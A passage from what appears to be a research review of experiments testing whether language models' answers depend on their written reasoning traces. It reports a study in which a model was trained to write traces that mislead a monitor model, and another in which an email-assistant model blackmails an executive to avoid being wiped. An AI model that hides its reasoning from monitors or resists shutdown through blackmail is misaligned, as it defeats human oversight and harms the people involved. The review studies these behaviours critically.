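In another version, the reward fell as the second trace took up more of the total text. This gave the model a reason to move its work on the second problem into the first trace, but it padded the first trace with more reasoning about the first problem. Deleting the padding did not reduce accuracy on the second problem. In both versions, the model had an easier way to score well than inventing a code. It didn't learn to hide its reasoning under these rewards, but the results don't rule out that it could.

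Baherwani and colleagues did produce a kind of private signal by using a different reward. They rewarded the model for answering correctly while writing a trace that would mislead an untrained model. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The untrained model followed the argument to the wrong answer, while the trained model used the cue word to find the first answer and gave that one. In the candle problem, such a trace might reach 81, continue with "wait" and end by arguing for 84, and the trained model would still answer 81.

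This is one of the clearest examples of an answer that depends on the trace but not on the trace's apparent argument. It arose because the training specifically rewarded misleading traces, so it is weak evidence of how often models do this without such training. The signal was also fairly crude, since anyone who compared the trace with the final answer would see that they disagreed.

### Learning from flawed traces

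Cui and colleagues describe a finding by Li and colleagues (2025, not the paper on circuit theorems) that altering numbers and final answers in long traces did little harm to the models trained on them. Changing the structure of the traces did more harm, so the small effect of the mistakes may not mean that the traces' reasoning doesn't matter.

But a model that learns from flawed traces doesn't have to reproduce their flaws. It might learn from them to break a problem into parts, check the result and try another method, and then carry out each step correctly in its own traces. The reasoning in those traces could be producing the model's answers even though the reasoning in the training examples was wrong.

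An experimenter can rule this out only by examining what the trained model writes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* did so and found that accuracy can rise while valid derivations become less common. This is stronger evidence that something other than sound reasoning contributed to the gains. However, an invalid derivation may contain several correct steps and one bad one, and the model may have used the correct ones.

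## What it shows when an edited trace leaves the answer unchanged

If an experimenter puts a mistake into a trace and the model still gives its original answer, the result has more than one possible explanation. The answer may already have been settled and the model wasn't using the trace, or the trace may carry out the computation and the model noticed the mistake and worked around it.

Suppose a question asks how many minutes pass between 9:47 on Monday and 14:12 on Wednesday. A model writes a trace with two lines:

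1. Two full days are 2,880 minutes, and 9:47 to 14:12 is another 265, which makes 3,145.
2. To check, Monday has 853 minutes left, Tuesday has 1,440 and Wednesday adds 852, which also makes 3,145.

An experimenter changes the total in line 1 to 3,245, and the model still answers 3,145. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The model can work out the answer by the direct path.
- Line 2 contains the same result.
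- The model noticed that 2,880 + 265 isn't 3,245 and repaired the mistake.
- The edit was too small to matter. This is unlikely for a wrong total, but an edit that changed "makes" to "gives" would leave everything the answer depends on in place.

The trace could have no effect on the answer only if the model gets from the question to the answer directly. An experimenter can test for this direct path by measuring how accurately the model answers without a trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another check, which is to hide the question when the model answers, so that the model can use only the corrupted trace.

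### Two steps that each suffice

Here are some invented probabilities that a model answers 3,145 when it has to answer immediately:

| Lines in the trace | Probability of "3,145" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.99 |
| Line 1 only | 0.98 |
| Line 2 only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

Removing line 1 alone lowers the probability by 0.02, and removing line 2 alone lowers it by 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.87. Someone who tested the lines only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes are present and either alone would have been enough.

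One way to divide the credit is to average a line's effect with and without the other line, much as the True-Thinking Score does:

credit for line 1 = ½ × [(0.99 − 0.97) + (0.98 − 0.12)] = 0.44

credit for line 2 = ½ × [(0.99 − 0.98) + (0.97 − 0.12)] = 0.43

Each credit is an average known in game theory as the Shapley value, and the two add up to 0.87. The number of combinations doubles with every extra step, so nobody can test them all for a trace of a hundred sentences. The credits also don't show how the model found the answer. It got 3,145 from line 1 and then confirmed it in line 2, but the two lines get almost the same credit because a model that reads the finished trace can get the answer from either one.

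Redundancy may partly explain why missing steps made so little difference in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 98% of problems right whether or not its trace had steps missing, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 92% to 89%. With scores this high, the models may also have been able to solve many problems by the direct path.

An influence can also be spread over so many sentences that no single edit would remove it. *Thought Branches* reports an experiment on 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model more likely to choose a wrong option. Like Zaman and Srivastava, the researchers took a trace written with the hint and placed it after the same question without the hint, but they used only the trace's opening sentences and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then repeated this with progressively longer openings.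 The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

### How often models repair mistakes

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, were among the first to distinguish open repairs from silent ones. They changed a number in correct traces for math word problems and let GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B continue. They checked by hand that each mistake would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it forward, so a right answer meant the model had recovered.

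In one example, a farm has 10 acres that each produce 5 tons of grapes. The altered trace gave the yield as 7 tons per acre, but the model went on to multiply 10 by 5 without mentioning the 7. Yee and colleagues count this as unfaithful because the text never identifies the mistake. That is a reasonable judgement about the wording, but the model departed from its trace on only one number and may have relied on the rest.

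All three models recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. For GPT-4, the larger mistakes led to more open repairs and fewer silent ones, while for Claude 3 Opus they led to slightly fewer open repairs and many more silent ones. For Llama-3, both kinds became more common. Yee and colleagues take the differences as evidence of two separate mechanisms. They also say that whatever increased one kind of repair decreased the other, but the Llama-3 results don't fit this.

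Newer reasoning models recover from most edits. Von Recum and colleagues made seven kinds of edit at five points in the traces of nine open-weight models, then had each model continue eight times. They counted a problem as a success if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer, and most models succeeded on nearly every problem. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. But every model had already solved all of the problems, so the models would probably recover less often on harder ones.

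At least one of the inserted mistakes was not a mistake. In a published example, the problem describes a two-digit number for which putting a 5 in front gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The inserted "wrong" step correctly restates this condition, so the model had no error to repair.

Von Recum and colleagues also measured how often the models wrote sentences expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. This is good evidence that the models reacted to the edits, but it doesn't show that they identified a mistake. One model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" in response to a correct step from another model.

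In eight of the nine models, inserting a wrong step lengthened the trace more than inserting a correct one did. For a model based on Llama 8B, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 20% and a correct one by 5%. This suggests that the models recovered from the error partly by writing more, so an unchanged answer may have depended on reasoning that the edit prompted.

Some models are much worse at this. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four small models not specially trained to reason solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the researchers told them where the mistakes were.

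### What the repairs look like

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, studied repairs in sums simple enough for a model to do in its head. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers, using traces in a fixed form such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They then changed a digit and let the model finish the trace:

| What the model did next | 60 traces labelled by hand | 3,072 traces labelled by a model |
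|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the mistake and corrected it | 73% | 67% |
| Carried the mistake through to a wrong answer | 3% | 12% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10% | 16% |
| Continued from the mistake but gave the right answer anyway | 13% | 6% |

Three of these rows would count as the same result in a test that recorded only the final answer. Kang and colleagues interpret the last two as cases where the model was justifying an answer it already had.

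That interpretation is doubtful for the unnecessary steps. In their example, the model must add 252 and 175, but the altered trace begins "252 + 500". The model continues with "− 325", which restores the original sum. It could have done this without knowing the total, since it only needed to know that 500 − 325 is 175. The last row is better evidence that the right answer came from somewhere other than the written steps, but the published example includes the words "Wait, let's recalc", so it isn't clearly distinct from open correction.

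### An edit can change the process it is testing

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that a model may normally use a step but stop using it once someone has altered it. As a transformer processes each token, it gives every earlier position a weight, called attention, that determines how much information it takes from that position. If a wrong number looks out of place, the model could give it less weight and take the information from other positions.

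In one experiment, researchers altered a number in the second addition of each trace, for example by changing "511 + 30" to "611 + 30". The model wrote the matching result, 641 in this example, only 21% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use attention weights recorded from unedited problems, the rate rose to 73%. With weights recorded from other edited problems, the rate was 15%, so the increase didn't come merely from fixing the weights.

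In this case, the ordinary edit greatly understated how much the model relies on the number in an unaltered trace. The evidence comes from one step of a very simple task, and the pattern was weaker in most of the other steps where it appeared. Forcing a model's attention is also an unnatural intervention, so 73% may not be the true rate either.

### When the edit causes the change

A changed answer can also mislead, by suggesting that the original answer depended on the text that was replaced. The new text may have caused the change by introducing an error or a distraction.

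In one edit, von Recum and colleagues replaced a step with the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after this text raised the success rate by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on how early in the trace the edit came. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the rate by less than one point. "Wait" supplied none of the missing reasoning, so much of the harm from the unrelated text probably came from the model continuing with the wrong topic.

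Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Chains* that an incomplete trace could be worse than none. They measured how many tokens four models normally used, then limited each model to between 10% and 70% of that number. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% when told to answer without reasoning and 17% when limited to half its usual tokens. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% without reasoning and 17% with a shortened trace. At a limit of 10%, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got no problems right, while Grok 4.1 still scored 83%.

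Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished argument misleads the model, which fills the gap with something that contradicts the earlier steps. But they limited the tokens while the model was writing, so a model that ran out before giving any answer would also have scored zero, and they don't report how often this happened. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0% when it had to reason in plain language with 30% or 50% of its usual tokens, and missing answers are a likelier explanation than wrong ones. Truncation tests like those of Lanham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for an answer after the cut.

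The scores without reasoning are also surprisingly high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored around 50% on AIME, but no more than 10% on another difficult competition, HMMT. The instruction to answer directly may not always have stopped the model from reasoning.

For these reasons, the results are weak evidence that partial reasoning misleads models. They are better evidence that models differ in how much truncation they tolerate, although Su and colleagues don't establish why Grok 4.1 did so well. It may rely less on its trace, finish its reasoning earlier or be better at keeping to a limit.

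### Letting the model write the alternative

Resampling avoids unnatural text by having the model write its own replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it to measure the importance of each sentence:

1. They keep the trace up to the sentence and delete that sentence and everything after it.
2. The model writes a new sentence and continues to an answer. They repeat this 100 times.
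3. They discard continuations where the new sentence means much the same as the old one, according to an automatic measure of similarity.
4. They also run 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.
5. They compare the two sets of answers.

If P(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a when the model writes a different sentence, and Q(a) is the share when it keeps the original, then

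importance = sum over all answers of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

A sentence's importance is zero if the continuations that keep it and those with a different sentence give each answer equally often, and it grows as the two sets of answers diverge. Suppose 80% of the continuations that keep a sentence give 19 and the rest give 20, while 30% of those with a different sentence give 19 and the rest give 20. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

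Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, but the first of those binary digits is a zero that doesn't count. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a large rise in accuracy at that sentence, but if the model is forced to answer there, accuracy is zero, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

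The two methods generally give different results for which sentences matter. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. When they used resampling, sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, such as a decision to go back and reconsider, had the largest effect. They found the same pattern in a second model.

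A calculation step can have a low score and still be essential to the answer. Resampling measures which choices change the outcome, but once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, it will nearly always write much the same calculation, which leaves few real alternatives to compare. The scores also become unreliable when there are fewer than about ten different alternatives.

### Removing an idea for good

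A model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore resamples repeatedly and counts how many rounds it takes until the idea stops reappearing. It then calculates the idea's importance using only the continuations where the idea never reappears.

They tried this on a scenario where a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In traces that ended in blackmail, sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the model's decision. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

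The contrast is less informative than it looks. If a plan to threaten the executive never appears in a trace, the trace is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever led the model to drop the plan. The small effect of the survival sentences is more interesting, but the emails in the prompt already mention the wipe, so a tendency to avoid being wiped could affect the decision by the direct path even if stating it in the trace makes no difference. The researchers don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation played a part.

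They also compared resampled sentences with other insertions, including handwritten ones. An automatic judge examined the text around each insertion and decided whether the model had reacted to it. Here is how often it found no effect:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 25% | 14% | 9% |
| Another model's trace | 26% | 26% | 24% |
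| The same model's trace, in another context | 28% | 18% | 23% |
| Resampled at that point | 11% | 7% | 32% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences less often than other kinds of edits, as one would expect if it tends to dismiss text it wouldn't have written. In mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences most often, though its average reaction to them was still slightly stronger than to other edits. Given this mixed result, handwritten edits don't always understate the influence of a trace.

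Resampling can also show that a sentence matters more or less than its wording suggests. In another experiment from *Thought Branches*, Qwen3-8B read résumés and decided whether to interview each candidate. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already made rejection nearly certain. For one résumé, the mild remark "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points.

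### What each method can establish

| Method | What a changed answer suggests | What an unchanged answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace and force an answer | The model couldn't yet give its final answer | Whether further reasoning would have changed the answer |
| Alter a step and force an answer | The model uses that text, unless it copied a stated answer or the edit disrupted it | Whether other steps contain the same information |
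| Alter a step and let the model continue | The mistake affected later reasoning, if the change exceeds chance variation | Whether the model ignored the mistake or repaired it |
| Remove several steps together | The model needed at least one of them | Whether writing those steps helped to produce the rest |
| Resample from a step | The choice of that step affected the outcome | Whether the model would have reached the answer without a trace |

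Additional controls can narrow some of these gaps. Inserting a harmless sentence in the same style as the mistake would show how much of the effect comes from disruption. Reading what the model writes next would show whether it openly corrected the mistake, but not whether it did so silently.

If resampled traces all end in the same answer, there are two possible explanations. Suppose a model writes a hundred different traces to work out the number of minutes between a time on Monday and a time on Wednesday, and always answers 3,145. It may have fixed the answer before it started writing, or it may have done the arithmetic correctly every time. The first explanation is unlikely if the model usually gets similar questions wrong without a trace, but both remain possible if it usually gets them right.

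## How dependence varies with task difficulty and model capability

If a model can usually answer a kind of question without a trace, it is hard to tell whether a particular trace produced the answer. Several researchers have proposed that the answer depends heavily on the trace when the task exceeds what the model can do without one, and only weakly when it doesn't. Difficulty in this sense is relative to the model, since one model may need to write out a sum that another can do in a single pass.

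If a model gets the right answer only with a trace, then almost by definition the answer depends on the trace in some way. It is less certain that this dependence ends when the model no longer needs a trace, because the model may still use one. Kudo and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B, which could solve most of their arithmetic problems without a trace but seemed to reuse the trace's written results when it had one.

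Researchers can't tell from the theoretical limit on single-pass computation which ordinary questions a model can answer without a trace, so they have to test models of different abilities on questions of different difficulty.

### Addition problems and model size

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared a series of their own models, with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, on the eight tasks from their main experiments. They measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without a trace, because repeating the truncation and error-insertion tests for every model would have needed too much computation. This measure had ranked the tasks in much the same order as the full tests.

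The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every other model, including the smaller ones, on six. The two exceptions to the latter pattern, AQuA and LogiQA, fit the hypothesis because even the largest model did badly on them without a trace.

Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a trace, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that these models weren't yet capable of using one. If so, dependence is greatest on tasks that a model can solve only with a trace.

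They then tested addition, where they could control the difficulty directly. The models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. In one trace, the largest model added eight numbers in pairs to get 181 + 140 + 79 + 92, then wrote the total, 492. Models of every size changed their answers less often on easier sums, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones on the same kind of sum.

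Part of this pattern is a matter of arithmetic. If each question has one right answer, two answers can differ only when at least one of them is wrong, so

share of answers that differ ≤ error rate without a trace + error rate with a trace

On ARC (Easy), the largest model was wrong 4% of the time both with and without a reasoning trace, so its two sets of answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions. As addition problems get easier or models get better, both error rates approach zero and the answers have to agree, even if the model takes every answer from its trace when it has one. High agreement can therefore show that a model no longer needs a trace, but the model may still use one when it is available.

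Inserting mistakes into a trace can distinguish using the trace from needing it, because a model that uses its trace may follow a mistake even on a question it could have answered without the trace. The largest model rarely followed the mistakes on ARC (Easy), which suggests that it made little use of its traces there. But Lanham and colleagues didn't insert mistakes into the addition traces or the smaller models' traces, so the trends with difficulty and size are mostly evidence about whether models need their traces.

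### Answer order and accuracy

Bentham and colleagues repeated the size comparison in 2024 with three families of openly available models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN (up to 20 billion) and Pythia (up to 2.8 billion). Larger Llama 2 models more often gave the same answer with and without a trace, as Lanham and colleagues had found. In the Pythia family, models with about a billion parameters changed their answers more than smaller or larger ones did.

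That turning point is suspicious, because the Pythia models never did better than guessing on all eight tests. Bentham and colleagues found that the weak models tended to choose the same letter regardless of the question. A model that nearly always answers "A" will usually give the same answer with and without a trace, so the measure will count its traces as post-hoc.

To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often a model without a trace chose the same letter as before:

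normalised score = share with the same letter with and without a trace / share with the same letter after shuffling

Here are invented figures for two models on questions with four options:

| | Weak model | Capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Same letter with and without a trace | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Same letter after shuffling | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Normalised score | 1.0 | 3.0 |

When the answer options are reordered, the weak model keeps choosing the same letter. The capable model follows the right option to its new position, where it has the same letter only about a quarter of the time. After correction for this letter bias, the weak model appears to ignore its trace much less than the capable model does. This is a good reason to doubt the results for very small models, perhaps including those that Lanham and colleagues tested.

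Bentham and colleagues also found that the normalised score closely followed accuracy. A linear fit to accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% for the original score. They conclude that the measure may be too crude to provide much information about faithfulness.

But the correction could produce much of that correlation. Dividing by the share after shuffling raises the score most for models that answer correctly, so the normalised score depends partly on accuracy. The low figure for the original score doesn't rule out a relationship either, since a straight line fits badly if weak models repeat their answers because of a bias toward certain options and strong models repeat theirs because they are right. The limit set by the two error rates is a simpler objection, and it applies to both scores.

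Bentham and colleagues' addition results support the hypothesis less clearly than the earlier ones. If difficulty is relative to the model, the model that changes its answers most should be smaller for two-digit sums than for three-digit sums. For Llama 2, it was the 13-billion-parameter model for both. They note that they had only three sizes to compare, which may be too few to show a shift.

Accuracy also complicates other tests of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with human judgements of whether traces were faithful. Of the traces that people marked as unfaithful, 69% ended in wrong answers. Guessing that a trace was unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong worked at least as well as any of the purpose-built measures, though a language model judge did better. On wrong answers alone, none of the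 purpose-built measures did detectably better than chance.

Models tend to make more mistakes on harder questions, so these results suggest that difficulty does not guarantee faithfulness. A model may have to depend on its trace to answer a hard question, but if the answer is wrong, the trace may still misdescribe how the model reached it.

### "Reasoning Theater"

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of easy and hard questions in recent reasoning models. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions with four options. The easier questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and mostly require recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond and usually require several steps of reasoning.

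At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe used the model's internal activations up to that point. Probes limited to one token's activations did little better than chance, so the probe combined activations from the whole trace so far.
- Forced answering was an ordinary truncation test.
- A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and said which answer the first model had settled on, if any. Its instructions allowed it to say that the text did not yet show an answer, so that it would not solve the question itself.

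On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the reader needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative if the model keeps writing as though it were working out an answer it already holds with confidence.

They measure this with a performativity rate. For each method, they plot accuracy against the share of the trace completed and smooth the curve. They then compare the slopes at intervals of 5% and average the results:

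performativity rate = average of |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the reader's accuracy|

They also calculate the rate with forced answers in place of the probe:

| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
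| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate of performative reasoning was far lower on GPQA-Diamond, the harder test, than on MMLU. The rate for gpt-oss-120b also fell on GPQA-Diamond, but it was still more than half its MMLU rate.

The rate measures how far the text lags behind the model's internal state, which is not quite the same as how little the answer depends on the text. These invented figures assume straight lines, so each slope is simply the rise in accuracy over the whole trace:

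| Kind of trace | Probe: start to end | Reader: start to end | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer but states it late | 0.85 to 0.97 | 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.53 |
| The model finds the answer gradually | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.86 | 0.01 |
| The model states its answer at once, then defends it | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.01 |

The third kind of trace has a rate close to zero even though everything after the first line may have no effect on the answer. A low rate is evidence of dependence only if the model's forced answers were also poor at the start, as they were on GPQA-Diamond.

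A high rate is also limited evidence, because a probe may read an answer that the model doesn't use. The forced answers help, since they show that the model would have given much the same answer. But when the model finishes its trace normally, it might still take the answer from the text, and Boppana and colleagues didn't corrupt the traces to test this.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests more directly whether models use such information. The researchers removed the pattern associated with the answer from a model's activations and checked whether the model still answered correctly. In the setting with the largest effect, which used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the removal changed whether the answer was right in 55% of cases. For 7-billion-parameter models, the figure reached 23% on mathematics and 38% on a reasoning test called ProsQA.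 The readable information therefore often affected whether answers were correct, though the effect was much weaker in some settings.

### Confidence, hesitation and model size in the same study

Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of 522 MMLU traces, a probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. Truncating traces after the commitment boundary could not have shown this. For about two-fifths of these questions, the answer seems to have been almost fixed before the model wrote anything.

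One of these questions asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in option B stayed above 90%. Another question asks what a line of code would print in Python 3. The model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after considering each option. It then noticed the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. Even on an easy test, a trace can overturn an answer that the model had held with high confidence.

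Boppana and colleagues found that moments of reconsideration and sudden realisation made up 2% of steps in traces with consistently high confidence and 4.5% of steps in other traces. They say these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large changes in confidence, but the difference is more modest than that. Such moments are a sign of real uncertainty on average, but a single "wait" is not reliable evidence of it. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow changes in the probe's prediction, while in gpt-oss-120b they tended to come first.

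The study also compared models of different sizes on MMLU. In the full DeepSeek-R1, the probe could predict most final answers early in the trace. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters fell in between and differed little from one another. This broadly agrees with the 2023 results, but the smaller models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rather than going through the same training, so they differ from it in more than size.

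Two other studies report compatible patterns. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that on mathematics and logic problems, probes can usually predict the final answer with confidence only near the end of the trace. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined models choosing moves on a grid. In the shortest quarter of traces, the models typically committed to a move 32% of the way through, compared with 60% in the longest quarter. The long traces therefore typically contained more text before the decision than the short ones did. This fits the hypothesis if the models wrote more when a choice was harder, but length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

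### The same questions in eight languages

MMLU mostly tests recall and GPQA-Diamond mostly tests reasoning, so they differ in more than difficulty. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences by asking the same questions in eight languages. A model has usually seen less text in Yoruba than in English, so it may be unable to recall a fact in Yoruba that it knows in English. The web text collection that the paper used as a guide has about 2.8 trillion tokens in English and about 43,000 in Yoruba.

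One study predicted that models would depend more on their traces in languages with less text, but only for questions that require knowledge, because a model that has to calculate an answer should need its trace in every language. The study tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on professional translations of MMLU questions. Half the subjects required knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half required reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic.

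They altered each trace in four ways: keeping only the first third, replacing it with dots, replacing one word with its opposite, or rewording the first three-quarters and letting the model continue. If z is the probability of the model's original answer with its own trace, and z′ is the probability with the altered trace, then

reliance = log z − log z′

Replacing one word in the trace lowered the probability of the answer by more than about 1% for 4% of knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. When the edit did lower the probability, the drop was not significantly larger in languages with less text. Models therefore seem to have relied on the trace for more questions in those languages, but not to have relied on it more for each question.

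The contrast also appears in how often the edit changed the answer. Among knowledge questions for which a model gave usable answers in both languages, the edit changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40. This is some of the best evidence for the difficulty hypothesis, because the model and question stay the same and only the language changes.

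The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Resck and colleagues measured reliance in three ways for each of the four alterations, giving twelve comparisons between knowledge and reasoning questions. Eleven differed in the predicted direction, but only seven were statistically significant. When they kept the first third of the trace, the trend for knowledge questions was not significant. For reasoning questions in that test, models depended more on the rest of the trace in languages with more text. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, showed almost no trend on knowledge questions.

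Missing answers are another problem. The models gave a usable trace and answer to 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and the questions that remain may be unusual. When Resck and colleagues left out the two models with the most gaps, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions fell to about a third of its original size and was no longer significant. The one-word edits were also less reliable in Bengali and Swahili, where about half changed a single word as intended, compared with about two-thirds in English.

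Models depended more on their reasoning traces in languages where they were less confident on average, but within a single language they depended no more on the trace for the answers they were least confident in. Resck and colleagues argue that a cause at the level of the whole language would produce this pattern.

That explanation is only partly convincing, since a model can recall some facts and not others in any language. The way confidence was measured may explain the result better. Resck and colleagues measured it after the model had written its trace, when it typically gave its answer a probability of almost 1. A model that had just worked out an answer could be as confident as one that had recalled it. A better test would compare questions the model gets right without a trace with questions it gets wrong without one.

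### Where the results conflict

| Study | Measure | Harder questions | Larger or stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | How often removing the trace changes the answer | More dependence | Less, above 13 billion parameters |
| Boppana and colleagues | How early the answer is available, and how far the text lags behind | Answer available later | Answer available earlier |
| Resck and colleagues | How much an altered trace lowers the answer's probability | More dependence where the model knows less, on knowledge questions | Not compared by size |
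| Scalena and colleagues | How far through the trace the answer settles | Less important than the choice of model | Not compared by size |
| Zhao and colleagues | How many steps have almost no effect | Not compared directly | Fewer such steps, with exceptions |

Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than difficulty, which they note differs from the result in "Reasoning Theater". But they excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without a trace, which could hide an effect of difficulty.

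Suppose that a model either knows an answer at once or finds it halfway through its trace. Here are invented figures for two tests with 100 questions each:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can answer at once | 80 | 20 |
| Questions it answers halfway through the trace | 20 | 80 |
| Average position of the answer, all questions | 10% | 40% |
| Average position, without the questions it can answer at once | 50% | 50% |

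Task difficulty has a large effect on how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, but the effect is no longer large when the experimenter excludes questions the model can answer immediately. The remaining differences may largely reflect how much each model tends to check its answers. Scalena and colleagues did not include a test that mainly required recall, the type on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning.

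The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. "Reasoning Theater" found very different performativity rates for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, so the choice of model matters there too. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 averaged 688 tokens when it considered other answers before its final one, and 306 tokens when it didn't. They suggest that models may spend a larger share of the trace choosing between answers when the task is more complex.

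A model that needs a trace may not need all of it. Boppana and colleagues found that they could stop DeepSeek-R1 halfway through its GPQA-Diamond traces, on average, and keep 97% of its accuracy, although they give a more cautious estimate of 30% saved in their abstract. On MMLU, they could save 68% of the tokens with the same loss of accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues found that fewer steps were decorative in larger models, which conflicts with what one might expect if larger models depend less on their traces. Their eight models came from different families and had different training, whereas Lanham and colleagues compared models from one series.

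The share of decorative steps, meaning steps that do not affect the answer, also differs from how much the answer depends on the trace as a whole. Suppose one model writes ten steps and another writes four, and three steps affect the answer in each case. The decorative share is 70% for the first model and 25% for the second, even if both depend equally on their traces. A larger model could therefore have a lower share simply because it repeats itself less.

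The step scores also come from changing numbers in the trace, not from removing it. A more capable model might score higher because it is better at finding the useful information in a single step when the surrounding numbers are wrong. The same model could also answer more questions without any trace. The results would conflict directly only if the same models, on the same questions, depended on their traces less by one measure and more by the other, and nobody has yet run that comparison.

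### As models do more without a trace

If the hypothesis is right, a later model may not depend on its trace for a task where an earlier model did. Brauer and colleagues recently measured what large open-weight models can do without written reasoning. One of their problems gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, among other equations, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to double 51, subtract 21, triple the result and subtract 79, which gives 164.

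| Model | Chain of equations | Sum of two atomic numbers or similar facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 | 18% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning switched off | 31% | 39% |

When they have to answer immediately, these models still fail most problems that need only a few steps. Kimi K2.5 does better than Kimi K2 on both tasks, which fits the expectation that models get better at answering without a trace. But Kimi K2 has more parameters than DeepSeek V3 and does worse on the equations, so the improvement isn't uniform. The figures also don't cover the strongest closed models, which may do considerably better.

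Testing only immediate answers can overestimate how much a model needs its written steps, because the model may answer more accurately after producing meaningless filler. When given examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 produced such filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

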